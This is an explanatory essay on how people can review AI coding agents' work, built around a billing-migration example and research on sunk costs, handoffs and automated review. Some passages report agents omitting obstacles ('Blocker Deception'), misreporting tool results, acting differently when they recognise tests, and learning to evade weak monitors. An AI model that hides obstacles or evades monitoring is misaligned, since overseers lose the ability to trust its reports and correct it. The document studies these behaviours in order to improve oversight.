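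This separation is easiest for a company that uses an agent but doesn't train it. The company can't reward the agent directly, although the developer might later do so using records the company shares. When a developer runs agents on its own projects, there are more ways that project results can affect training. For example, the developer might train the next model only on projects that lasted. That favours behaviour that has benefits after the handoff, even if those benefits aren't part of any reward formula, much like the selection among agents that Krueger and colleagues tested.

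Reviewers can also let the results of one episode influence a later one. If last year's migration went smoothly, they may approve this year's more readily, and if the developer trains on approvals, that change will affect training. This link is weaker because the agent that did the earlier work has already received its reward. It is also hard to remove without forbidding reviewers to learn from experience.

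The separation is therefore a matter of degree. A score that the developer gives each episode a year later rewards a particular agent's plan, while a general rule, such as testing a full year of invoices, does not. Keeping some checks out of training altogether also helps, because an agent trained against a weak monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. The year-end audit remains a more independent test if it never becomes a reward.

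### Catching delayed harm later

The billing company can release the new system to a small group of customers first. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000 at random, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But the rounding fault affects nobody until a contract year ends, so a larger group wouldn't reveal it any sooner. The company would do better to start with customers whose contract year ends next month. It can also find harm to outsiders, such as the broken accounting software, by asking the first group what went wrong.

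Reversible steps limit the damage from faults that reviewers miss. The company might keep the old database for 13 months so that it can switch back after the first year-end. This works only while both databases receive every new invoice and payment. If the old one stops receiving them in March, switching back in January means re-entering ten months of records. Even if the company restored everything, customers wouldn't get back the time they spent repairing their software.

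A reviewer has to review the whole chain to find steps that are harmful only in combination. At the reading speed assumed earlier, rereading the first 20 hours at the halfway point would take an hour and a quarter, adding about a fifth to the six reviewer-hours the project already needs. The reviewer would compare the current system with the original rather than with the previous episode's version, and could see that the search tool reaches closed accounts. A measure such as structural erosion could help if the team tracks it across episodes, because the small rise in each episode looks harmless on its own.

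The company can also schedule audits of past approvals. Figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the problems that will disappear on their own do so within the first few months, so an audit after three months would mostly find ones that are likely to stay. Faults tied to a date need another audit after that date. For each fault, the auditor should ask whether the reviewer could have seen it at the time. If so, the review was careless or rushed; otherwise, blaming the reviewer would achieve little, and the procedure needs a new test.

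An audit of the code can't measure whether the team still understands it. To measure that, the company could adapt the second half of the experiment by Borg and colleagues. Every few months, a developer who didn't work on the migration would make a small change, such as a new refund rule, without an agent's help. If similar changes take two hours in spring and two days in autumn, the team is losing its understanding of the system, even if every invoice is still correct.

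## Are reviewers reluctant to reject work that is nearly finished?

People often finish projects they would never have started, and reviewers of agents' work probably do too. Sometimes they are right, because there may be little left to do. But experiments suggest that people also weigh money and effort they can't get back. The evidence is mixed, and attempts to repeat one of the founding experiments have mostly failed or only partly succeeded. The problem is most serious when a fault in an early decision appears only after several approvals.

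### When starting again is cheaper

Suppose the billing agent stops after 32 of its planned 40 hours. At the first checkpoint, the reviewer approved the new tables, which allow one refund per invoice. But the agent has now found thousands of old invoices that the company refunded in stages.

The company can keep the tables and work around the flaw. The agent then needs its remaining 8 hours, and the reviewer needs 12 hours to check all the special cases. Or the company can start again with better tables. That takes the agent 25 hours, because it can reuse its tests and what it learned about the old records, and takes the reviewer 3. At invented prices of $10 for an agent-hour and $100 for a reviewer-hour, the costs are:

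| | Agent time still needed | Reviewer time still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8 hours ($80) | 12 hours ($1,200) | $1,280 |
| Start again | 25 hours ($250) | 3 hours ($300) | $550 |

If both routes lead to an equally good system, the company should start again. Neither total includes the first 32 hours, because the company has already spent them whatever it does next. Economists call this a sunk cost.

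A reviewer who counts those hours anyway might feel that starting again wastes $320 of agent time. That raises its apparent cost to $870, which is still less than the $1,280 cost of continuing. But at the rate calculated earlier for five-hour episodes, the reviewer has also spent 4.8 hours on the project, worth $480. Adding that raises the apparent cost of starting again to $1,350, so continuing looks cheaper. When agents are cheap, reviewers may be swayed more by the time they have spent themselves than by the agent time already used.

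But continuing would be the better choice, at $280, if the flaw affected only a few invoices and the workaround took 2 reviewer-hours. The two routes would cost the same if the workaround took 4.7 reviewer-hours.

A new attempt can also fail. If every attempt costs $550 and the company repeats it until one works, starting again is cheaper on average as long as fewer than 57% of attempts fail. The cost of continuing is also uncertain. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described trying to coach an author's agent through a change that it never got right. A reviewer who continues because they expect 4 hours of corrections, and then needs 12, has made the wrong choice because of a poor estimate rather than sunk costs.

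### Would you finish the plane?

In the best-known experiments on this, Arkes and Blumer (*The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, 1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just started selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Some students read that their own project was 90% complete, while others read that it was only a proposal. In further versions, the company belonged to somebody else.

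| Situation | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Your company can finish the plane with the last $1 million of a $10 million budget | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your company could start a plane for $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your company could start a plane for $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company can finish its plane with the last $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company could start a plane for $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

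Arkes and Blumer attribute the gap to a wish not to appear wasteful, since stopping would mean admitting that the first $9 million was wasted. In a follow-up, students with a nearly finished plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% among students who had only a proposal. Past spending may make people more optimistic, or they may become more optimistic to justify a decision they have already made.

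But some of the students may have been reasoning soundly. Those with a nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for one more million, and even an inferior plane might earn back that last million. The other groups could buy only a $1 million plane for $1 million or a $10 million plane for $10 million.

In another experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at the normal price of $15 or at a random discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with discounts used 3.3. This is a cleaner test, because everyone could see the same plays. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference disappeared in the second half of the season.

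Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 such comparisons. In decisions about whether to continue a project, people with more sunk costs were on average 0.44 standard deviations more willing to continue, though results varied widely between studies. If willingness follows a bell curve, a random person with more sunk costs would be more willing to continue than a random person with fewer about 62% of the time. On the same assumption, the gap between 85% and 17% in the plane experiment is about two standard deviations, so the effect in that famous example is much larger than is typical.

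### Money spent or nearness to the end?

The students with the 90% complete plane had spent a lot, but they were also close to finishing. In 1993, Conlon and Garland separated the effects of spending and completion and found that people's willingness to keep investing in a research project depended mainly on how complete it was. The follow-up, *Too Close to Quit* (1998), found the same among experienced bank managers and two groups of graduate students, with no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

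The evidence from software projects is less clear-cut. In one experiment, business students became more willing to continue a project as both spending and completion rose, but they justified their choice more by the money spent than by how much was complete. They were also less willing to continue when they had an alternative.

*The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013) cites research suggesting that people near the end of a project may start to treat finishing as the goal and lose sight of what the project was for. It also cites research in which people increasingly concealed bad news as completion approached. In the billing project, this could affect what the reviewer tells a manager in the seventh episode.

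Nearness to completion is also a good reason to continue, as Meyer's own experiment shows. Meyer asked 482 people, chosen for their involvement in projects, about a project with a planned cost of $25 million and an expected return of 30%, whose forecast cost had risen to $33.5 million. A 30% return on the original budget means the finished project would be worth $32.5 million, so it would lose money overall. Meyer therefore considered it a failing project, and 64% of respondents chose to continue.

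In one version, though, the company had already spent $27.5 million. Finishing would cost another $6 million, while stopping would recover about $14 million in equipment and materials. Even so, finishing would leave the company $12.5 million better off than stopping. Respondents who continued in that version were right, even though the project should never have started. Meyer's 64% is therefore poor evidence of bias, at least for the versions close to completion.

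People also dislike undoing progress, even when they can see that doing so would save effort. In *Doubling-Back Aversion* (2025), Cho and Critcher tested 2,524 adults across four studies, using walks through virtual reality and other tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Common Cognitive Bias Gets a Name, Definition* describes one of these studies, in which 75% of participants switched to an easier task when the researchers presented the switch simply as a change, but only 25% did when they presented it as going back.

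People were put off by losing the progress they had made and, separately, by having a larger share of the task ahead of them. They didn't misjudge which route was longer, so the billing reviewer might correctly work out that starting again costs $550 and still dislike the idea because the project would go from 80% complete to zero.

### Do people defend their earlier decisions?

Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw proposed that people do this partly to justify their own earlier decisions. If so, a reviewer who approved the billing tables would find it harder to reject them later than someone who had never seen them.

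Staw asked business students to imagine being the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of two product divisions would receive an extra $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

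Another possible explanation, besides self-justification, is that a student who picks a division may have a reason to believe in it, unlike a student who reads about somebody else's choice, and one bad result needn't overturn that belief.

The result has also been hard to repeat. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the situation in which escalation should be strongest, where people are responsible for a choice that has gone badly, and found no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported a larger attempt in *Economics and Business Review* (2021). Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and who had chosen that division made no detectable difference.

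That study was about 50% larger than Staw's and would probably have detected even a fairly small effect. But Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues did not. This difference could matter if people escalate because they have defended a decision. Code reviewers also differ in whether they write out their reasons for approving or only click a button.

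Later work hasn't settled the question. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's record of replications lists the Polish study as failed and a 2022 study as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result.

Escalation has many other proposed causes, which *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) compared in a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research. A failure to replicate Staw's experiment is therefore evidence mainly against self-justification, and provides little evidence about whether people are reluctant to stop just before the end.

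### What changes when an agent did the work

None of these experiments had people review an AI agent's work, so applying them to checkpoints takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference is the price of labor. If a human programmer had spent 32 hours on the billing project and starting again took another 25 hours at $100 each, doing so would cost $2,800 including review, while finishing would cost $2,000. A flaw that justifies restarting an agent's work would then justify only a workaround if a person had done the work. In the example, starting again is cheaper as long as an agent-hour costs less than about $53.

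Reviewers who learned their habits when code took a lot of work to write may accept too many workarounds. They may also underestimate how much of their time a workaround takes, because they have to correct the agent, while a restart mostly takes the agent's time.

Rejecting an agent's work should also hurt fewer feelings. Newman and colleagues asked developers whether authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 31% agreed while 12% disagreed. Interviewees suggested that authors feel less ownership of code that AI wrote. When the reviewer also uses AI, the author can blame AI for the code and the reviewer can blame it for the criticism. Some reviewers felt freer to raise small points or worried less about their tone.

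More than half of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, so the change seems modest. The question also covered comments in general, and telling a colleague to throw away a week's work is harsher than asking for a clearer variable name. Colleagues may also still press for a quick decision, and one of Newman's interviewees said "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Reviewers may be reluctant to reject nearly finished work even when it cost little to produce. If nearness to completion matters more than money spent, as Conlon and Garland found, a project that is 80% complete will be hard to abandon whatever the first 80% cost. People can also care about effort that wasn't their own. Białek and colleagues cite research by Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. It is unclear whether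 people would respond the same way to a machine's effort.

The reviewer's own effort is a sunk cost either way. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn a lottery ticket by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Of those people, 23% kept the worse ticket. Around a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. Most people did swap, so reviewers may cling to the old tables in only a minority of cases.

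### Making late rejection easier

Explaining sunk costs to reviewers probably won't be enough. Arkes and Blumer asked students which of two ski trips they would take if they had paid for both, a more expensive one or a more enjoyable one. About a third chose the more expensive trip, whether or not they had studied economics, and even when an economics lecturer handed out the question in class. Roth and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from economic training across the studies they combined.

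Writing down the grounds for rejection before work starts has better support. Meyer reports that when Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992, setting minimum targets in advance reduced escalation the most. The billing team could decide at the outset to redesign the tables if they can't store every kind of refund, or if a workaround would take more than five reviewer-hours. The five-hour limit is based on the break-even point of 4.7 hours. A limit on total spending would be less useful, because it could stop a project that needs only one more day of cheap work.

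The team can also ask a new reviewer to decide. Someone who never approved the tables has no earlier approval to defend, but will still see a project that is 80% complete. Students in the plane experiment were less willing to finish the plane when it belonged to another company, but 64% still wanted it finished. The 2022 study that FORRT lists as mixed examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, so the benefit is uncertain.

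A new reviewer also needs time to learn about the project. If that takes two hours, it costs $200, while changing a wrong decision to continue saves $730. The second opinion therefore pays for itself if it changes the decision in more than about 27% of such cases. The team could improve the odds by first showing the new reviewer only the two routes and what each still requires, leaving out the hours already spent. The original reviewer should probably help with the estimates, since an outsider could easily overlook some of the work the workaround involves.

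Reviewing the design early reduces the problem. If the reviewer rejects the tables after the first five-hour episode, the team loses $50 of work, and nobody has built anything on them yet. People also seem more willing to reject a plan than a single action. But a reviewer can only reject a flaw that is visible, and the staged refunds might not turn up until the agent copies the old records. The team could find such flaws earlier by having the agent try a sample of the strangest records, such as disputed invoices and partial refunds, before it builds the rest.

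It also helps to show people the cost of stopping regularly. Meyer cites a proposal by Staw and Ross to estimate that cost before a project begins and show it again at each major review. For an agent project, it is useful to show the current cost of starting again next to the cost of finishing. The reviewer can then compare the two options at every checkpoint, rather than first considering a restart during an emergency in the seventh episode.

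A restart also looks like an overrun that somebody has to explain, and a budget for restarts could remove that obstacle. If one in five projects like this one needs a restart, setting aside $110 per project would cover the average cost. None of the experiments above tested such a budget, but it resembles another suggestion from Staw and Ross, that one failed project shouldn't put a manager's job at risk, because people with less to lose by admitting a mistake should be less committed to it.

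Agents also let a reviewer try a restart before choosing it. The billing company could keep the existing work and give another agent five hours, or $50, to build new tables and load the staged refunds. If the new tables fail, the company has lost little and can return to the workaround. If they work, the reviewer can compare two working designs and choose the new one without having to start over.

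## What must an agent hand over for a person to review it?

A person can review an agent's work only if checking a claim takes less effort than redoing the work and doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Otherwise, the reviewer has to trust the agent or redo the work.

In the billing project, the reviewer has about half an hour for each five-hour episode, half of it spent getting back into the project. Suppose the agent claims that every March invoice has the same total in the old and new databases. The reviewer could check this in several ways, with invented times:

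| Check | Reviewer time | What the reviewer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's summary | 1 minute | The agent's word |
| Rerun a test that the agent wrote | 2 minutes | That the test compares the right things |
| Run the finance department's script, which compares the databases currency by currency | 3 minutes | The script and the old records |
| Work out the new records again by hand | Several days | The old records |

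Only the finance script is independent of the agent and takes little effort to use. If the agent wrongly treats yen as having cents, its own test may divide the old amounts by a hundred before comparing them with the new ones, and every total will match despite the error.

The reviewer could also compare a few invoices by eye, but should choose them personally. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including a faulty invoice if 5% are faulty, but only an 11% chance if the fault is limited to yen invoices and they make up 0.2% of the total. Checking one invoice in each currency would reveal the yen fault with far less reading.

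Some claims, such as "these tables will be easy to extend", take a lot of work to check and are only opinions without some kind of demonstration. The reviewer can ask the agent for one, such as adding a new kind of refund to a scratch copy and showing how many tables it had to change.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish reviewability from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review if its author gives no reasons or test evidence. An author who explains the intent, limits the risk and admits what is uncertain can make even an unfinished change easy to review.

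### Three approvals and $900 million

In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank transfer without understanding what it would do. The bank handled the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it Citibank's own money, as though Revlon had repaid the whole loan. Judge Jesse Furman's ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), explains how this happened.

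To pay the interest, the staff entered a full repayment in the bank's loan software and tried to divert the principal (the sum Revlon had borrowed) to an internal Citibank account. According to the manual, they had to enter that account in three fields. One person filled in only the field labelled "principal", a second checked the entry, and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that one field was enough.

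The software then warned that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount, and the interest would have left the bank in a correct transfer too. A line comparing the $7.8 million that the staff expected to send with the $900 million about to be sent would probably have stopped them, while a fourth approver who shared their belief about the fields would probably have approved the transfer.

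Citibank noticed the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, and an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022.

The billing reviewer could make a similar mistake, because a setting that gives every currency two decimal places looks reasonable. Someone who doesn't know the software can still understand a line showing that a ¥12,000 invoice has become ¥120. A handoff should therefore show the effect of a change as well as the instructions that produce it.

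### What belongs in the handoff

A reviewable handoff starts with the goal as the agent understood it, next to the person's original wording. Comparing the two helps the reviewer catch good work on the wrong problem. Without the original wording, the reviewer can only check the work against the agent's paraphrase of the task. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

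The reviewer also needs the change itself, because a description can leave parts of it out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents made up tools, called real ones with the wrong inputs, or misreported what a tool had returned. For code, the project's version-control system can list every changed line without relying on the agent's memory. For data, the handoff should include examples from before and after the change.

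Departures from the plan need their own entry. In the study of shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The plan stops being a reliable guide when the agent learns something halfway through, such as that the old database stores refunds as negative invoices. A program can help by listing every changed file that the plan didn't mention, but it can't detect when the agent edited an expected file in an unexpected way.

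An agent should give the reviewer the command, input data and expected result needed to reproduce its evidence, along with the name of whoever wrote the check. It should also state what the check leaves out, so that the reviewer doesn't take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. For example, the agent might note that it tested only March's invoices, so the results don't cover the end of the year.

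The handoff also has to list obstacles and skipped steps. A reviewer who can test the agent's statements may still never think to ask about something it left out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the company's new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. An agent can therefore behave better during a task and still report less fully on what went wrong.

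OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". Whether the model meant to deceive makes little difference to the reviewer, because the handoff looks the same either way. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. If the model is more forthcoming when it recognises a test, it may leave out obstacles more often in ordinary work than in tests.

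OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This is good evidence for explicitly asking agents about obstacles, which takes almost no effort. But a company that uses the same model in its own software may have to write such instructions itself, and some omissions will remain. A test program can count the tests it skipped, and a log can list the commands that failed. If the log contains nine failed commands and the agent reports no obstacles, the reviewer can start with those commands.

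The agent should separately list any actions that nobody can undo, such as sending emails, deleting records or replacing passwords. The reviewer can no longer prevent these actions, but can warn the people affected and avoid approving later work that assumes they never happened. Irreversible actions are rare, so the list should usually be short enough to read in full.

Finally, the agent should state what decision it needs. It should ask a specific question that requires an answer, such as "Should the tables store the number of decimal places for each currency?", because "Please review" invites a general impression. AWS recommends setting a time limit for approvals and a safe fallback, usually blocking the operation, for when nobody responds. The handoff should name that fallback so the reviewer knows whether the next episode will start if they don't respond.

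### One episode, two handoffs

Suppose that in the third billing episode, the agent writes the program that copies invoices and tries it on the records for March. It could hand over the work like this:

> The invoice copy program is complete. It follows the approved table design, supports all currencies and handles errors thoroughly. All tests pass, and the totals match those in the old system. The program is ready for the next stage.

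The reviewer can't tell from this account which totals the agent compared, who wrote the tests or whether all the tests ran. Each sentence may seem true to the agent, but a reviewer who has to respond quickly can only take the account on trust.

For the same work, a better handoff would contain:

| Part | What the agent hands over |
|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Copy March's invoices and refunds into the new tables without changing any amount. The original request follows in full. |
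| Actual change | A copy program of 380 lines, of which 45 convert amounts. One new column links each refund to its invoice. Three sample invoices in each currency show the old and new amounts. |
| Departures from the plan | The plan expected separate refund records, but the old database stores refunds as negative invoices. The program now separates them by sign. |
| Evidence | The finance department's script, with the command to run it. Euro and dollar totals match. The 96 yen invoices total ¥8,412,000 in the old database and ¥84,120 in the new one. |
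| Obstacles and skipped steps | 202 of 214 tests ran and passed. The other 12 need a file of disputed invoices that is missing from this computer. The agent found no rule for currencies without cents and assumed that all currencies have them. |
| What nobody can undo | The agent created a new password for the payment provider, which cancelled the old one. Any other program that used the old password has stopped working. |
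| Decision requested | Should the tables store the number of decimal places for each currency? This changes the approved design. The next episode will not start without an answer. |

The work is no better in the second version, and the yen amounts are still wrong, but the reviewer can see the fault within a minute, confirm it in three minutes and decide what the next agent should do. The reviewer also learns that nobody has tested disputed invoices, and can ask which other programs used the old password.

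The second handoff depends on a script that the finance department had already written. Without such a script, somebody has to write one before the agent starts, or the reviewer has to compare sample invoices by hand. The second handoff also takes more agent time to prepare. At the earlier prices of $10 for an agent-hour and $100 for a reviewer-hour, an extra 15 minutes of agent time costs $2.50, which pays for itself if it saves the reviewer a minute and a half.

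### How large a change can a person review?

Older studies suggest that reviewers find fewer defects per line in larger changes. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when a change exceeded a few hundred lines or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. Cohen recommended keeping reviews below 200 to 400 lines.

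These figures don't show what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Large changes may include more routine code with fewer defects to find. Cohen's company, SmartBear, also sells code review software. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) found a similar pattern in 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft, where a smaller share of comments were useful when a change touched more files.

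In the billing example, the reviewer has 15 minutes for reading, but the copy program has 380 lines. At Cohen's limit of 500 lines an hour, the reviewer could carefully read only 125 lines in that time, and the whole program would take at least 46 minutes. Either the company allows more time or the reviewer has to choose what to read.

The agent can help by grouping its changes by kind. If 45 lines convert amounts and 200 only set up connections and names, the reviewer can read the 45 closely and skim the rest. But an agent that chooses which lines matter may overlook the ones it has misunderstood. So the company could set its own rule, such as requiring a person to read every line that changes an amount of money, and the reviewer could also read a few other passages at random.

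Unclear handoffs can also lead to extra rounds of questions. Rahman and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. He and colleagues found no such increase at the company that doubled its output, so the effect may depend on the project. In the billing example, every extra round could add another 15 minutes of getting back into the work.

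The comments people leave on agents' code give some idea of what they find missing. Rahman and colleagues also cite Haider and Zimmermann, who sorted 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests into 12 themes. Besides whether the code worked, reviewers often raised documentation, testing, security, style and code organisation. An agent could deal with some of these before the handoff if the team wrote down what it expects.

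### When explanations help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as law-school entrance exam questions. People were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues looked for conditions in which explanations do help. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers defined overreliance as agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

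Explanations made little difference on easy mazes. On hard mazes, people who saw an easily understood explanation relied less on wrong advice than people who saw only the answer. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn a larger bonus for being right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. On this view, many explanations fail because they don't make checking easier. That supports the test at the start of this section, but a maze is an ideal case because a person can trace a proposed route to see whether it works. An agent's explanation of why it chose a table design is harder to check.

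Plans seem to have the same weakness as other explanations. For *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked 248 people to work with AI agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agents wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agents did well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but people easily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. Having approved a plan is therefore a weak reason to skip reviewing the evidence at the end of the episode.

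A trace, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, contains far more detail than a plan, but people struggle to use it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer, and participants found ordinary traces cumbersome. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A team that only asked reviewers whether they liked the display could easily overestimate how much it helped.

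AWS advises giving the reviewer the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, the sources of its data and the possible consequences. It warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the action. Mitchell and colleagues are more sceptical about the reasoning, citing evidence that an agent's stated reasons may not be what drove its actions. The two positions are compatible if the reviewer uses the reasoning to decide where to look. For example, a note that the agent "assumed two decimal places" is a useful lead even if it isn't the whole explanation. The reviewer would still need to check the currencies if the agent wrote that it had "carefully verified all currencies".

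Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at the output, and that somebody has to supervise agents as they work. They are clearly right about actions that nobody can undo. For other errors, a record of commands and failed attempts gives the reviewer some of what a live supervisor would have seen, but the reviewer sees it hours later and probably reads only a small part.

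### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may simply accept it, as the radiologists often did with the AI's wrong ratings. One remedy is to show the answer later.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it and then change their answer if they wished. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think about the problem.

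The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but people still followed some wrong advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit went mainly to people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, so forcing a judgment may be less effective for the reviewers who most need it.

At a billing checkpoint, the software could show the reviewer five old invoices, including one in yen, and ask what each amount should be in the new database. It would show the agent's amounts only after the reviewer had answered. A reviewer who writes down ¥12,000 and then sees ¥120 can spot the mismatch without remembering the rule about cents.

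Suppose this adds two minutes to each review. With the earlier figures, an episode contains half a fault on average, and a missed fault spoils another five agent-hours of work, which take an hour to repair. If the next review would catch any fault that this one misses, the extra step saves as much time as it takes when it raises the catch rate by about seven percentage points. A smaller increase would justify the step if a missed fault would reach customers.

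Reviewers will get used to this step too, particularly if the questions never change. It works best for a few important claims that a person can judge from the original records. Asking reviewers to forecast every test result would use up time and teach them to type anything that lets them continue.

### Can a handoff be too polished?

A clear summary saves time, but good writing can make work look more thoroughly checked than it is. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar problem in code review, where a polished description and generated tests can still leave a reviewer unsure about unusual cases and who will maintain the code.

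Watanabe and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, found that coding agents describe their pull requests in systematically different ways, and that features of these descriptions are associated with how much people engage and whether they merge the change. Better descriptions may help reviewers, they may persuade reviewers, or agents that write better code may also write better descriptions.

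The most direct protection is to show the reviewer the original task, the sample invoices and the finance script's results before the agent's account. A fixed form also leaves less room for phrases like "thorough error handling", which sound good but are too vague to be proven wrong. But the agent can fill in a form as smoothly as it writes a paragraph. The second billing handoff is useful because it includes the yen totals, and it would be nearly worthless if the agent had instead typed "all totals match" in the evidence row.

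A company shouldn't deliberately write bad summaries to keep reviewers alert. A confusing handoff takes more effort to check, and the maze experiments suggest that people check less when checking is harder.

### Who should produce the evidence?

The agent should report its assumptions and its reasons for departing from the plan, because it may be the only source for them. Anything that another system can record should also come from that system. In the billing project, the version-control system can list the changed lines, the test program can report skipped tests, and the email server can list the sent messages. These records should go directly to the reviewer, and the agent should not have permission to edit them.

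AWS recommends saving the full context of a decision before asking for approval. The reviewer can then open the details from the approval screen, which highlights the main points. Saving the context first also lets a later auditor see what the reviewer saw, provided nobody can change it afterwards. AWS also recommends recording who approved, when, and why.

Important checks should come from someone who understands what result the company needs. For example, the finance department knows that the amount on a yen invoice must not change, and can write that check before the agent starts. If the agent writes both the program and the test, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. A second agent may help, but it may repeat the first agent's assumption if it reads that agent's summary.

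The person who set the task can also prepare the agent's work before a colleague reviews it, which fits developers' preference for doing more work before review. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through an automated review and fix the problems it finds before submitting a change. The person who set the task should also read the agent's work, confirm that it solves the right problem, and remove changes nobody asked for.

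Cohen's Cisco study offers some support for this kind of preparation. Reviewers found far fewer defects when authors added notes to guide them through a change. Writing the notes might have helped authors find their own mistakes, or reading them might have made reviewers less careful. Cohen concluded from a sample of 300 reviews that reviewers were still reading carefully and that the code had fewer defects. Those authors were explaining code they had written themselves. Someone who asks an agent to write the notes and passes them on unread doesn't get the same chance to notice a mistake.

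The person who prepares the handoff also shouldn't just add another signature for the next person to rely on. Citibank already had three people in the chain. In the billing project, the preparer could sign a specific statement, such as "I ran the finance script at 3 p.m. and the yen totals don't match". The reviewer can repeat that check in three minutes, but can't test a statement like "I have reviewed this".

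## Can automated review extend human attention?

Automated review can take over narrow decisions, such as whether to block a dangerous command, and in Anthropic's test it made these decisions far better than people did. There is much less evidence that it can judge whether five hours of an agent's work serves its purpose. A model that reviews another model's work may miss the same faults the other model missed, in which case the review adds little.

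### Replacing, selecting and assisting

An automated reviewer can decide in place of a person, as when a model approves or blocks the billing agent's commands. It can choose what a person sees, for example by passing on only the changes that look risky. Or it can help a person review, by explaining unfamiliar code or suggesting comments.

Suppose that a model and a person each catch 80% of faults and that their mistakes are unrelated:

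| Arrangement | Faults caught | Reading left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 80% | None |
| The person reviews only what the model flags | 64% | Some |
| Both review everything, and either can stop the work | 96% | All of it |

Selection catches the fewest faults, because the model has to flag a fault and the person then has to recognise it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). It may still suit a tired reviewer, who would catch far fewer than 80% of faults if they had to read everything.

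Automated review can backfire if it makes the human reviewer careless. Suppose the model catches half of the faults, and a person working alone misses 20%. If the person relaxes and misses more than 40% of the faults the model leaves behind, more faults get through than if the person had worked alone.

Developers already mix these uses. Newman and colleagues surveyed 996 developers, of whom 79% used AI to understand a pull request, 25% to decide which of its changes to focus on, 13% to choose between pull requests, and 23% to post review comments that nobody had checked. Most thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

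Developers who used AI for reviews didn't find it easier to keep up. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

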